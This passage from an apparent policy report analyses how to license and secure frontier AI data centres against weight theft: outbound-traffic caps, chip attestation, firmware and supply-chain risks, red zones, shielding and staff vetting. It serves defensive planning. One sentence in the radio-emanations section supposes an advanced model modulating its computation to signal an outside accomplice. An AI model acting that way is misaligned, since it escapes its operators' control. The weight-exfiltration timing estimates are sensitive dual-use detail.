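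For the example's ten million users, with the weights compressed fourfold, the same reduction would mean that stealing the weights takes about five and a half months. That is short of two years but far better than 20 hours, and customers would notice no difference. This protection depends on the thief not also controlling the checking machine.

Model weights could be stolen much faster from a service that produces images and speech as well as text. With one image and half an hour of speech a day, each user would receive about 1,000 times as much data as with text alone. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control up to 0.2% of a service's accounts and hide data in a tenth of what they receive. On those assumptions, stealing the example model from a text service with ten million users would take more than 11 years, but only about four days if the service also produced images and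 speech. They suggest keeping the machines that hold the language model separate from those that produce images and speech, so that only text leaves the protected area.

Anthropic already has a looser kind of outbound control. In May 2025 it announced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights, with security software that can block traffic when it detects unusual network use. It hopes eventually to make the limits low enough that it would be very hard to steal the weights without being detected first. To add the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. A regulator could reasonably ask every licensed site to do the same.

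For a public service, a licence could therefore require the operator to measure and report outbound traffic, cap it not far above what customers use, and have samples of the output checked independently. The strict limit would apply only to models the developer keeps for internal use. This would leave the public models easier to steal, so the regulator would also have to decide which models are too dangerous to offer to the public on those terms.

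### Training across several sites

The conflict is even greater when a developer trains one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted storage devices.

During a normal run, training sites constantly exchange gradients (the corrections to the weights). One full set can be as large as the model, and sending 8 trillion bits at 32 kilobits per second would take almost eight years. Even if engineers reduced the data a thousandfold, each exchange would take about three days.

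A courier would be much faster, since one terabyte fits on a single drive. Thiergart mentions that sites might exchange gradients by courier once a day during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This is speculative, and the draft acknowledges that the rule may make training across distant sites impossible. The authors might relax the rule if further research showed that encrypted long-distance links were safe enough. Until then, a developer that wanted to comply would have to do each training run at a single site.

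It is unclear what counts as a single facility. If the whole Abilene campus is one facility, one enclave could cover all eight buildings meant for OpenAI, with protected cables between them. If each building is a separate facility, OpenAI could not use them together for an ordinary training run. Thiergart has not yet settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A licensing law would have to settle this before construction began.

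Methods that need less communication between sites would make the rule easier to follow. But if a government restricted research on these methods, as *The Closing Window* proposes, large, licensed sites would find it harder to meet the security standard.

### What can still get out

The outbound limit works because weights are large, so it does little to protect anything small. It also doesn't stop a thief from learning from the model's answers.

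Someone with access to a model can distil it by collecting its outputs and training another model to imitate them. At 1,000 tokens per second, the example enclave would release about 63 billion tokens of potential training data in two years. If the operator compressed the text to 2 bits per token to serve more customers, the total could reach a trillion. Brown and colleagues note that imitations usually perform much worse than the original. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a model's refusals might prevent an imitator from copying its most dangerous abilities. It also cites research in which attackers recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design by sending it requests. The suggested defences are to detect such attempts and restrict the accounts responsible, which can be done without slowing the cable.

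An intruder may not need to take the model out of the data centre. Redwood Research warns that hackers inside the data centre could run it there, unmonitored, for their own purposes. A working cyberattack would require only a few thousand tokens of output, which the hackers could send out in seconds.

Forensic watermarks might help investigators trace a breach if they find a stolen copy of the model. Brown and colleagues hid a short code in a model's weights that recorded where and when the copy was made, and they could still read it after further training. However, they did not test the code against deliberate attempts to remove it, and a model trained to imitate the original's outputs would have new weights without the code.

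Research secrets are even harder to contain. A 100-page description of a new training method is about 2.4 million bits, so it could leave the example enclave in 75 seconds. Researchers would also write many such documents on the outer network, outside any enclave, where only the air gap and the staff protect them.

Encryption keys are even smaller, typically 256 bits, so one could pass through a 32-kilobit-per-second connection in less than a hundredth of a second. A thief who had secretly copied a drive while a courier was taking weights from one enclave to another would need only the key to read the copy. The operator would have to keep the key in hardware that never releases it in readable form, and require two people to approve its use.

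## Securing chips, firmware and the supply chain

An accelerator cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so a machine has to decrypt the model's weights before using them. The model is then only as safe as the chips, their firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls hardware) and the companies that made and delivered them.

### From the storage drive to the accelerator and back

If a developer keeps a model on a drive at a rented site, someone could steal or copy the drive. The developer can therefore encrypt the drive and keep the key on a separate server, which releases it only to a machine verified as safe.

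The machine first has to start up without running anything an attacker has altered. Secure boot does this using a hardware root of trust, a component whose keys and first instructions nobody can change after manufacture. This component checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. Thiergart requires accelerators to reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host, the computer the accelerators are attached to.

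The developer, who may be in another city, then needs evidence that all this has happened. Attestation provides it: the chip gives a cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it is running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for Nvidia's H100, because Nvidia has published few of the details:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip.
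2. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. A checking program on the host follows a chain of certificates from the second key back to Nvidia, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
4. The chip sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware.
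5. The program compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia. If any of them differ, the developer should withhold the key.

A successful check shows that the chip is genuine and runs the firmware Nvidia intended, but it does not show whether the firmware has flaws or which building the chip is in.

Once the key arrives, the host decrypts the weights. To stop an administrator from reading them from memory, the CPU keeps them in a confidential virtual machine, a protected environment that the rest of the host cannot read. The CPU encrypts the weights again before sending them to the accelerators, in case someone is listening on the connection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a transfer speed of about 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. At that speed, eight accelerators could load the model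 in roughly 13 seconds.

The weights are readable again inside the accelerator, so memory isolation has to keep the host and other customers out. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading about four million locations through which a host can normally inspect and control the chip. With the protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not documented what those locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless.

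Thiergart requires tamper protection wherever weights exist in readable form, because isolation does not stop someone from opening the chip. The chip must detect interference, and it might respond by erasing its data.

A large model runs on several accelerators, and a spy could tap the links between them. Thiergart therefore requires the accelerators to encrypt this traffic and to check each other's identity without relying on the host.

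After a round of training, the accelerator must finish encrypting the new weights before it lets the host read the memory that holds them again. It must also wipe its own copy before another customer uses the chip.

### Firmware and management controllers

Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where many ordinary security tools can't inspect it. An intruder who gets into it can keep access after the operating system is reinstalled, or even after the disk is replaced.

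Baseboard management controllers, which administrators use to control servers remotely, are especially useful to attackers because they can change start-up settings and firmware. Researchers have found controllers that leaked passwords, accepted commands through insecure remote interfaces or gave attackers a way into the server itself. Large sites buy thousands of identical servers, so one such flaw might expose a whole data hall.

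A customer can also plant bad firmware. Some cloud companies rent out "bare metal", meaning a whole server without the provider's software running beneath the customer's. A malicious customer could alter the start-up firmware before returning the server, then use it to spy on the next customer. The operator can defend against this by accepting only signed firmware updates and checking the firmware between customers.

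Confidential computing helps here because its designers assumed that an attacker might control the management controller. But it protects only confidentiality and integrity, as Gu and colleagues point out, so whoever controls the host can still shut the work down. The operator may need that power to stop a dangerous model, so a licence should limit who can use it rather than remove it.

### Shared and faulty hardware

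Cloud operators often divide a server, or even one accelerator, among several customers. Guo and Tomlinson list several ways one customer could harm another. A customer's program might escape its virtual machine and reach the host or another customer's memory. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory properly, the next customer may find some of the previous customer's data. Researchers have also shown that they can cause memory errors in GPUs that make a model much less accurate. A customer could also run work designed to overload the power or cooling.

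The simplest way to protect frontier weights is not to share their servers with other workloads. Each accelerator that Asad and Grunseid tested has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six of the eight in a server. A rule against sharing would therefore waste little capacity. It would waste more at a site that ran many small models, but most of those models would not need this level of protection.

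Silent data corruption needs different safeguards, because a chip that produces wrong results can still be genuine, run the right firmware and pass attestation. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips escape factory tests. Google addresses the problem by screening its hardware, checking results in software and building in redundancy. Nvidia advertises that its newest generation of chips, Rubin, can test themselves without downtime.

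A licence should require regular tests and a record of failures, partly because sabotage can look like a fault. If a training run produces strange numbers, engineers may blame a bad chip and replace it without asking whether somebody altered the data.

### What current accelerators deliver

Confidential computing is fast enough for many uses. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on eight Nvidia B200 accelerators with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1% to 3%, but poorly configured inference by 30% to 40%. Much of the difference arose because each instruction from the host to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one experiment, the protection made each step 2.4 times slower when the host sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4% slower when it bundled them into a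 single package.

Training slowed by 10% to 13% because the accelerators exchange so much encrypted data. If all the work at Abilene slowed that much and the chips lasted four years, Oracle would lose the equivalent of at least $1 billion a year from its $40 billion of chips. The figure for a large site could be higher, because the test used a single server and Asad and Grunseid expect protected traffic between servers to be harder to handle. They did not test whether the protection resists attack.

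Thiergart found two main gaps between the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and the SL5 standard. First, Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to protect itself whatever the CPU does. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine has effectively broken the accelerator's protection too, and they cite a long series of flaws found in Intel's and AMD's protected environments. On Nvidia's larger B300 systems, the untrusted host also runs the software that controls the switches between accelerators, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

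A hostile host may learn about a chip's work without breaking in. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's H100 encrypted the content of the commands it exchanged with the host, but not most of the labels attached to them. An attacker could use these labels to follow what kind of work was happening, and might be able to repeat or reorder some commands. The researchers reported the problem to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels as well.

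The second gap is that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to defeat the protected environments of recent Intel and AMD processors. Earlier research had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. The researchers could then present a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own while running work with no protection. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update.

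The accelerator is harder to attack than the CPU. Its memory is in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues think that trying to probe it would probably destroy it. An attacker is more likely to target the CPU, which is another reason to stop depending on it.

A foreign hacker usually has difficulty getting physical access to servers, but an operator can easily open its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that customers have to trust the cloud company to secure the hardware physically, whatever the attestation shows. A tenant at a guarded site may accept that, but it is a worse problem for a regulator who wants to check the operator itself. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying where a machine is, or releasing secrets only to listed processors in secure places. A regulator could keep such a list for each licensed site, but somebody would have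 to inspect the machines to compile it.

Newer chips come closer to SL5. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia has extended confidential computing across all of it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every connection inside the protected system is encrypted. The rack is in production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. The rack better protects a large model spread over dozens of chips, but the CPUs are still part of the protected system, and SL5 would require each accelerator to defend itself against them.

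Larger protected systems also make attestation more complicated. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches as one system. A site with 100,000 accelerators in such racks would have about 150,000 processors to check. If one in a thousand failed because of a missed update or a loose cable, the operator would have 150 alarms to investigate, and a real attack could be among them. A licence would need to specify what happens after a failed check. Removing the affected rack from protected work until someone finds the cause would be safer than letting staff dismiss the alarm.

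### Buying hardware that can be trusted

Attestation relies on the manufacturer, so it offers little protection against someone who altered the design or the chip before Nvidia burned in the key. Thiergart warns that hardware backdoors installed during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because intense demand has shortened product development times.

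Software can also arrive with malicious code hidden in it. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models.

The SL5 standard takes most of its supply-chain rules from NIST's existing guidance. An operator must keep an inventory of its suppliers that records what each one provides and how critical it is, and must keep assessing them against the same criteria. Security terms in the main contract must also bind subcontractors, and the operator should extend its checks to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. At Abilene, these duties would fall mainly on Oracle for the chips and on Crusoe for the electrical equipment.

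Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the operator must test a sample to check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding a feature that fails on every chip, but poorly for finding a few chips that somebody has altered. If an attacker has tampered with 10 accelerators in a delivery of 50,000 and the operator tests 500 at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the 10 is less than 10%. To raise it to 90%, the operator would have to test more than 10,000, and a well-hidden backdoor might still pass.

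Physical inspection can find other problems. The standard calls for inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Inspecting every chip this way would be expensive, so an operator might concentrate on deliveries with a broken seal or a gap in their shipping records.

Counterfeit accelerators are easier to detect than other counterfeit parts, because a fake H100 would have no valid certificate from Nvidia and should fail attestation. Parts such as power supplies may not support attestation, so for these the standard recommends lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, though private companies can use it only when working for the government.

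All these rules are hard to impose on a supplier that the operator cannot easily replace, such as Nvidia. Thiergart wants operators to use several suppliers where feasible and allows other precautions where the market has too few suppliers. A regulator could help by imposing the same terms on every licensed operator, so that a supplier could not sell to a less demanding one instead.

### ETSI's specification and Nvidia's requirements

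A regulator that wants requirements less demanding than SL5 could start with two recent documents. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, is a voluntary specification from a European standards body, which describes it as a security baseline for the platforms that train and run AI models. Nvidia's *Security and Identity Management* is part of the company's published requirements for AI clouds.

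ETSI uses "shall" for what a platform must do to comply and "should" for recommendations. Many of the protections that matter most for model weights are only recommended.

| Subject | ETSI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up safely | Secure boot mandatory | Secure boot and a hardware root of trust mandatory |
| Management controllers | No specific rule, but no remote access with full administrator rights | A separate, restricted network with no direct access from the internet |
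| Separating tenants | Isolation mandatory; doing it in hardware recommended | Firm physical or logical isolation; wiping of drives and memory between tenants |
| Stored models and data | Confidentiality mandatory; tying decryption to a particular accelerator recommended | Encryption of all stored data |
| Link between CPU and accelerator | Protection recommended | No specific rule; encryption of all network traffic |
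| Attestation | Mentioned as an example | No specific rule |
| Logs | Mandatory, with restricted access; protection against alteration recommended | Mandatory; kept for at least 30 days |
| Outside check | None specified | A SOC 2 report |

Nvidia is more specific about the daily work of running a cloud. Its rules on management networks and wiping would directly address several of Guo and Tomlinson's threats, and an inspector could easily check compliance. ETSI covers AI models in more detail. For example, it requires a way to resume training after an attack or failure, and recommends a tamper-proof record of how each model was made. It also requires manufacturers to disable external debugging ports, which engineers use to examine a chip during development and an attacker could use later.

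Neither ETSI's requirements nor Nvidia's would be enough for a frontier site. A platform could comply with ETSI while sending weights unprotected between the CPU and the accelerators, because ETSI only recommends protecting that link. Nvidia's 30-day minimum for keeping logs is too short if the outbound limit is meant to stretch a theft over two years, because the records of how the thief got in would be gone by the time anyone noticed. Nvidia also accepts the simplest kind of SOC 2 report, which assesses the design of a company's controls at one moment rather than how well they work over several months.

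A regulator could still adopt ETSI's mandatory rules, make the most important recommendations compulsory and add Nvidia's rules on controllers and wiping. The law should not simply refer to Nvidia's web page, though, because Nvidia could then change the conditions of every licence by editing the page. Nvidia's rules also might not suit a site full of Google's chips.

### A condition that no product on sale can meet

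If a regulator required every licensed accelerator to control its own memory isolation and resist physical attack, as SL5 does, no operator could comply in 2026, however much it spent. Thiergart lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Respondents ranked confidential computing for key components fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, so they evidently regard both as unfinished.

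The regulator could wait to require a suitable chip until one is on sale. This would avoid a rule that operators cannot meet, but it would also give chip makers little reason to build the chip. Security features take years to develop, and manufacturers have to include them before they finalise a design. If manufacturers also waited for customers before starting work, the chip could be delayed indefinitely.

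Compensating measures can start immediately, but they have to stop the same attacker that the missing feature would have stopped. Locked racks and a two-person rule for opening servers make physical tampering harder, but they do nothing about a hacker who has taken over the host remotely. The operator could counter that hacker by restricting each server to one tenant and allowing only the combined, verified programs that Thiergart suggests for weight enclaves. These measures could reduce the need for new chip features, though they would complicate the developer's work. An applicant should have to explain which attack each substitute stops, because a long list of unrelated precautions can look impressive while leaving the original vulnerability in place.

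The third option is to set a deadline. The licence might require any accelerator installed after the start of 2031 to protect its memory without help from the CPU. Manufacturers would know what to design, and operators could keep using chips installed earlier until they wore out. The risk is that by 2031 nobody sells a compliant chip, or only one company does and charges whatever it likes. A small country might have this problem even if the technology existed, since Nvidia is unlikely to redesign an accelerator for Singapore alone.

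The best choice is probably to demand compensating measures now and set a date for the rule to apply to new purchases, with a review about two years before it. The regulator should agree the date with other countries if it can, and ask chip makers in confidence what they are already designing. It should also decide in advance what happens if the new chips are late. A proportionate response would be to let sites keep running with their compensating measures, but bar them from holding any model more capable than those they already have until the chips arrive. Postponing the rule for everyone would reward manufacturers for delay, and closing the sites would punish operators for something they cannot control.

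## Buildings, access control and staff

Current processors are not built to resist physical attack, so the building and its staff have to keep attackers away from the machines. The SL5 standard takes most of its building rules from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

### Choosing and surrounding the site

A bad location is hard to fix later, so the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, a voluntary guide from 2026, recommends involving security staff before the company buys land or signs a lease. They should consider local threats, the legal jurisdiction, and present and future neighbours. For example, an office block overlooking the site may become a risk if a foreign company rents the top floor.

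The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the government rules in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, which implements its directive ICD 705. Under these rules, planners should find out who occupies nearby buildings, and a site may need extra protection if countries skilled in technical spying have diplomats in the area.

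If a licensing authority first sees an application when the building is finished, it can do little about the location. Under ICD 705, an accrediting official approves a construction security plan before the owner awards the contract. A facility licence could include the same early approval.

The secure rooms should have several layers of security around them, so that guards are likely to detect an intruder before the intruder reaches the inner wall. ODNI accepts a fence with a controlled gate, a building with its own access controls, alarmed offices around the room, or a compound with its own response force. These layers are optional in the United States, but a site that has them may use weaker walls and guards who take longer to respond. None of the layers would stop a drone or a missile, so those threats need different defences.

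### Inside the red zone

A red zone is a hardened area where people may process or store protected information. All hardware on the SL5 Network must be in a red zone, and so must every desk from which a researcher uses the network. A black zone is an area with no network path to protected information, and it can be in the same building as a red zone. A canteen or a hall of ordinary cloud servers could be a black zone.

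The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone enclose it without gaps. For most rooms, ODNI suggests a wall with three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing material between them. The wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over it above the ceiling tiles. If a room has no outer layers of security and its contents are not in safes, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood. Such a wall only delays an intruder, so alarms and guards are needed to detect and stop them.

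Thiergart prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them. Any required window must be unopenable and block light and radio waves. ODNI only asks designers to minimise windows. Builders must also seal the openings for air, power and fire suppression. ODNI requires steel bars or a grille across any vent or duct larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres), unless it is less than six inches wide in one direction.

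People enter a red zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The second door opens only after the first has closed and the system has confirmed the person's identity. Sensors check that nobody has followed them in, and the system requires a second form of identification, so a borrowed badge is not enough to get through.

Thiergart calls for mantraps at every entrance and exit, but having them at exits could be dangerous in a fire. ODNI has a more practical rule for emergency exits, which must have an alarm that is on day and night and must not open from outside. A licence should make the same exception for these doors.

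Red zones also need motion sensors and alarms on every entry point. Thiergart allows guards 15 minutes to respond if staff lock the protected material in approved safes whenever they leave, and five minutes if they do not. The five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data hall, because the weights stay on drives in the racks. ODNI allows 15 minutes even without safes if the site has outer layers of security.

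The extra ten minutes matter because a thief can carry a frontier model on a few drives. A guard driving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes, so a large campus might need several guard posts. A remote site could not rely on the local police.

### Radio waves and power lines

The changing currents in a computer's chips and cables give off radio waves, and changes in its power demand show up on the supply line. A spy with a sensitive receiver can sometimes use these signals to work out what the computer is processing without touching it. The US government calls measures against such leaks TEMPEST.

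Suppose a spy could recover 1,000 bits per second from emanations (an invented figure). Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Emanations are therefore a much greater danger to keys, passwords and research notes than to the weights. Thiergart also raises the possibility that an advanced model might vary its computation to send radio signals out of the building. An air gap would not prevent this, and a short message to an accomplice might be enough.

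The main defence against radio leaks is a continuous layer of metal in the walls, floor, ceiling and doors. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, compares the finished room to a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic waves. Engineers measure the effect in decibels (dB):

attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

For racks that handle protected models inside a weight enclave, the SL5 standard requires a second shield that provides 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts the signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a spy who could pick up an unshielded rack from a kilometre away would have to come within a centimetre of a shielded one.

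Physical distance also weakens the signal. A receiver one kilometre away gets a hundredth of the power it would get at 100 metres, a reduction of 20 dB. STIG Viewer's *ECTC 1*, an older US defence control, lists distance from the threat among the factors that determine TEMPEST measures, along with the volume and sensitivity of the information and physical control of the site. A regulator could limit signal strength at the edge of the land the operator controls, and let an operator with large grounds use less shielding. But distance does not protect against a receiver that a contractor has hidden inside the building. Thiergart has not settled whether racks need the full 100 dB.

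Red zones need dedicated conditioning equipment on the power line. A filter lets the steady mains current through but blocks faster variations that might reveal what the computers are doing. Slow changes, such as the start of a training run that draws hundreds of megawatts, would be harder to hide, but they reveal much less.

The SL5 standard also bans wireless devices from red zones, so phones and smart watches must stay outside and every sensor needs a cable. Read literally, the ban would exclude a technician who wears a wireless insulin pump, so a licence would need a procedure for medical exceptions.

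### The five staff levels

The SL5 standard gives every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the holder's access to protected models and critical systems. The US government has three levels for its own national security jobs, according to eCFR's *§ 1400.201 Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, and assigns them by how much damage the holder could do. In the SL5 scheme, the obligations become stricter at each step:

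| Level | Checks | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background form; new check every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Background form | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Background form | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Background form; interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
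| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months | Special rules for custodians of weights; restrictions after leaving |

People at SenL-5 may enter a red zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and supplier engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the operator logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present in the zone at all times.

These rules suit a data hall that few people enter but would be very awkward in an office. Because researchers' desks are also in red zones, a developer with 500 researchers on the SL5 Network would have to clear all of them to the level meant for custodians of the weights, or have someone escort them all day. Clearing all 500 would defeat the purpose of having a small, highly trusted group. A licence should probably reserve the SenL-5 rule for rooms with weight enclaves and allow a lower level in offices.

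It is also unclear whether two people must be present when nobody needs to be in the room. If so, each red zone would need about ten full-time staff to keep two people there day and night. Letting the operator lock and alarm an empty hall would be cheaper, and arguably safer, because nobody would be inside to bribe.

People's circumstances change between vetting checks, so the SL5 standard requires continuous monitoring. At the lowest levels, this means periodic checks of criminal records and audits of accounts. For SenL-5 staff, it means close monitoring of everything they do on the most restricted systems. A team from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department considers the warning signs together and can suspend someone's access. According to NIST's underlying control, some insider crimes follow long periods of resentment or conflict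 with colleagues, so a manager may notice a problem before any software detects it.

### What private employers can check

All staff would fill in what Thiergart calls a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form the US government uses for security clearances. The employer would check the answers against sources a private company may lawfully use, typically including court records, former employers, universities and, with permission, credit reports. Federal law stops most private employers from screening applicants with lie detectors.

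State law may limit the monitoring further. Thiergart asks whether the monitoring is feasible in California, which regulates background reports and employees' personal data, and in Illinois, which regulates biometric data. An Illinois site could still put fingerprint readers in its mantraps, but it would need a written release from each worker. The employer can make signing the release a condition of the job.

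Thiergart calls the five-level scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubts that it is enough. A foreign intelligence service can choose a recruit with no debts, no criminal record and excellent references. It can also threaten an honest employee's relatives abroad, which a search of court records would not reveal.

The US government has begun to offer help with vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed vetting help as something the partnerships could include. Because the offer covers AI companies, a landlord like Crusoe may not qualify.

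An operator can't apply for clearances without a sponsor, which must be either the government or a contractor that already has clearance, according to Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors*. An operator with no classified work may have no sponsor, so a licensing law that required government vetting would have to create a way for such operators to get it. Gekker and colleagues include vetting adapted to AI among their priorities, but their respondents did not rank it among the ten most important.

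### How this compares with ordinary practice

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and its National Cyber Security Centre publish voluntary guidance for ordinary data centres. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* (2022) says that no single approach suits every site and that owners should start with their own risk assessment. The operator is responsible for protecting the perimeter and the data hall, and security at a shared site should meet customers' expectations.

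The guidance emphasises meet-me rooms, where telecoms companies connect their cables to customers' equipment. It recommends cameras, locked racks, strict limits on access, searches of people entering and leaving, and destruction of old equipment. Exit searches are a good idea across a whole AI site. The guidance also recommends anonymisation, which might mean labelling racks with numbers instead of customers' names, so that a visitor cannot tell which one holds OpenAI's model.

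The Security Industry Association, like the SL5 standard, favours overlapping layers and minimal access. It also has a principle of "proportionate security friction", which means that controls should inconvenience people only as much as the risk justifies. Where two measures offer equal protection at equal cost, the operator should choose the one that disrupts work less. The SL5 standard allows far more friction because it assumes a far more capable attacker.

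Both guides let an operator decide that shielding or two-person presence is unnecessary. That is reasonable for an ordinary site, but a theft from a frontier site could harm outsiders, so a regulator would have to set the minimum there. In a survey reported by AFCOM, a data centre trade association, 84% of respondents had already changed their physical security requirements in the past 12 to 24 months. Common changes included better surveillance and stronger vetting of contractors.

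### Thousands of builders

If 5,000 people work on the construction of a site, one of them could hide a microphone or radio transmitter in a wall years before any weights arrive. ODNI recommends that US companies do the work with US citizens, but it also permits lawful permanent residents and some others, as well as foreign workers if the accrediting official approves precautions. US law generally restricts employers from preferring citizens to other protected workers unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. An operator following a voluntary standard might be unable to insist on citizens, but a licence condition with the force of law could allow it to do so.

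ODNI also suggests identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. Trained technicians watch uncleared workers if the official requires it. If one technician could watch 20 people, a site with 5,000 uncleared workers would need 250 technicians, which is hardly practical.

Dividing the work would be easier. Ordinary crews could put up the frame, the roof and the outdoor equipment, and a smaller vetted crew could install the inner walls, shielding and data cables. Inspectors would photograph each wall and conduit before anyone closed it. These measures would not catch everything, since an early crew might bury a device in the concrete, but they would concentrate surveillance where a device would be most useful.

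Large sites often start operating one building while crews are still finishing the next. For renovations, ODNI requires barriers that keep builders from reaching or seeing classified work. A licence could apply the same rule to a whole campus, with a separate gate and car park for the builders.

### Frequent chip replacement

If 5% of a site's 100,000 accelerators fail each year, technicians have to replace about 14 a day. An engineer from the manufacturer would need a SenL-5 escort, and a second authorised person would have to be present. If each repair takes an hour, the three people would work a combined 42 hours a day, which is manageable for a company that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips.

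The greater risk comes from repair teams carrying electronics into the red zone 14 times a day. The operator could instead let faults accumulate and send in a team once a week, which would reduce entries from about 5,000 a year to 52. Even if each fault put a whole eight-chip server out of use, only about 400 accelerators, or 0.4% of the total, would be idle at any time.

Replacing a whole generation of chips is harder because a rack of 72 accelerators does not fit through a mantrap built for one person. The site would need a larger version at the loading dock, where guards could search each rack for hidden devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that, under a treaty, all materials pass through monitored portals and inspectors count the chips by their unique identifiers, to stop countries from diverting them. It estimates that such portals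 could be ready in less than two years. A licensed site could use records from the same checks to show that nobody had swapped or removed a chip.

Old equipment needs as much care as new equipment because drives and firmware chips keep their data without power, though an accelerator's main memory does not. Destroying the drives on site would be safest. If the manufacturer wants a faulty accelerator back to diagnose the fault, the operator would first have to remove or erase any part that could hold data.

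### Coolant pipes through the wall

ODNI wrote its rules with offices in mind. A data hall has to get rid of far more heat, and much of it may leave through water pipes in the secure wall. For a 50-megawatt hall where the water warms by 10°C:

50 million watts ÷ (4.19 million joules per cubic metre per °C × 10°C) ≈ 1.2 cubic metres per second

At 3 metres per second, this flow needs a supply pipe and a return pipe, each about 70 centimetres wide. An intruder could not crawl through either pipe while water was flowing, but might manage it after the operator had drained the pipe for repairs. ODNI's rule on bars covers vents and ducts but does not mention pipes. Bars inside a pipe would slow the water and catch debris.

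Two large pipes are probably better than many small ones, with an alarm that sounds if either pipe empties and a locked grille that staff fit before draining it. Pipes less than six inches wide would avoid large openings, but the hall would need 22 in each direction, making 44 holes in a wall that should have as few as possible. ODNI lets the accrediting official approve alternatives such as the alarm and grille if they protect the room at least as well as the standard method.

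A metal pipe can also pick up electrical signals inside the room and carry them outside. ODNI's remedies are to ground the pipe or to fit a dielectric break, a section of non-conducting material. A break may work less well if the coolant conducts electricity.

Shielded racks make the problem much bigger. 100,000 accelerators fill about 1,400 racks at 72 per rack, and each liquid-cooled rack would need sealed openings for its cables and at least two pipes. Whether rack shielding is practical could therefore depend on how the open question about the 100 dB requirement is resolved.

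A campus might also want to cool several halls from one system. ODNI does not normally allow pipes that serve other areas to pass through a secure room, and Thiergart lists how to isolate shared cooling, power and fire suppression as another open question. The safest design gives each red zone its own cooling loop, but that requires more pumps and space.

### Cost and delay

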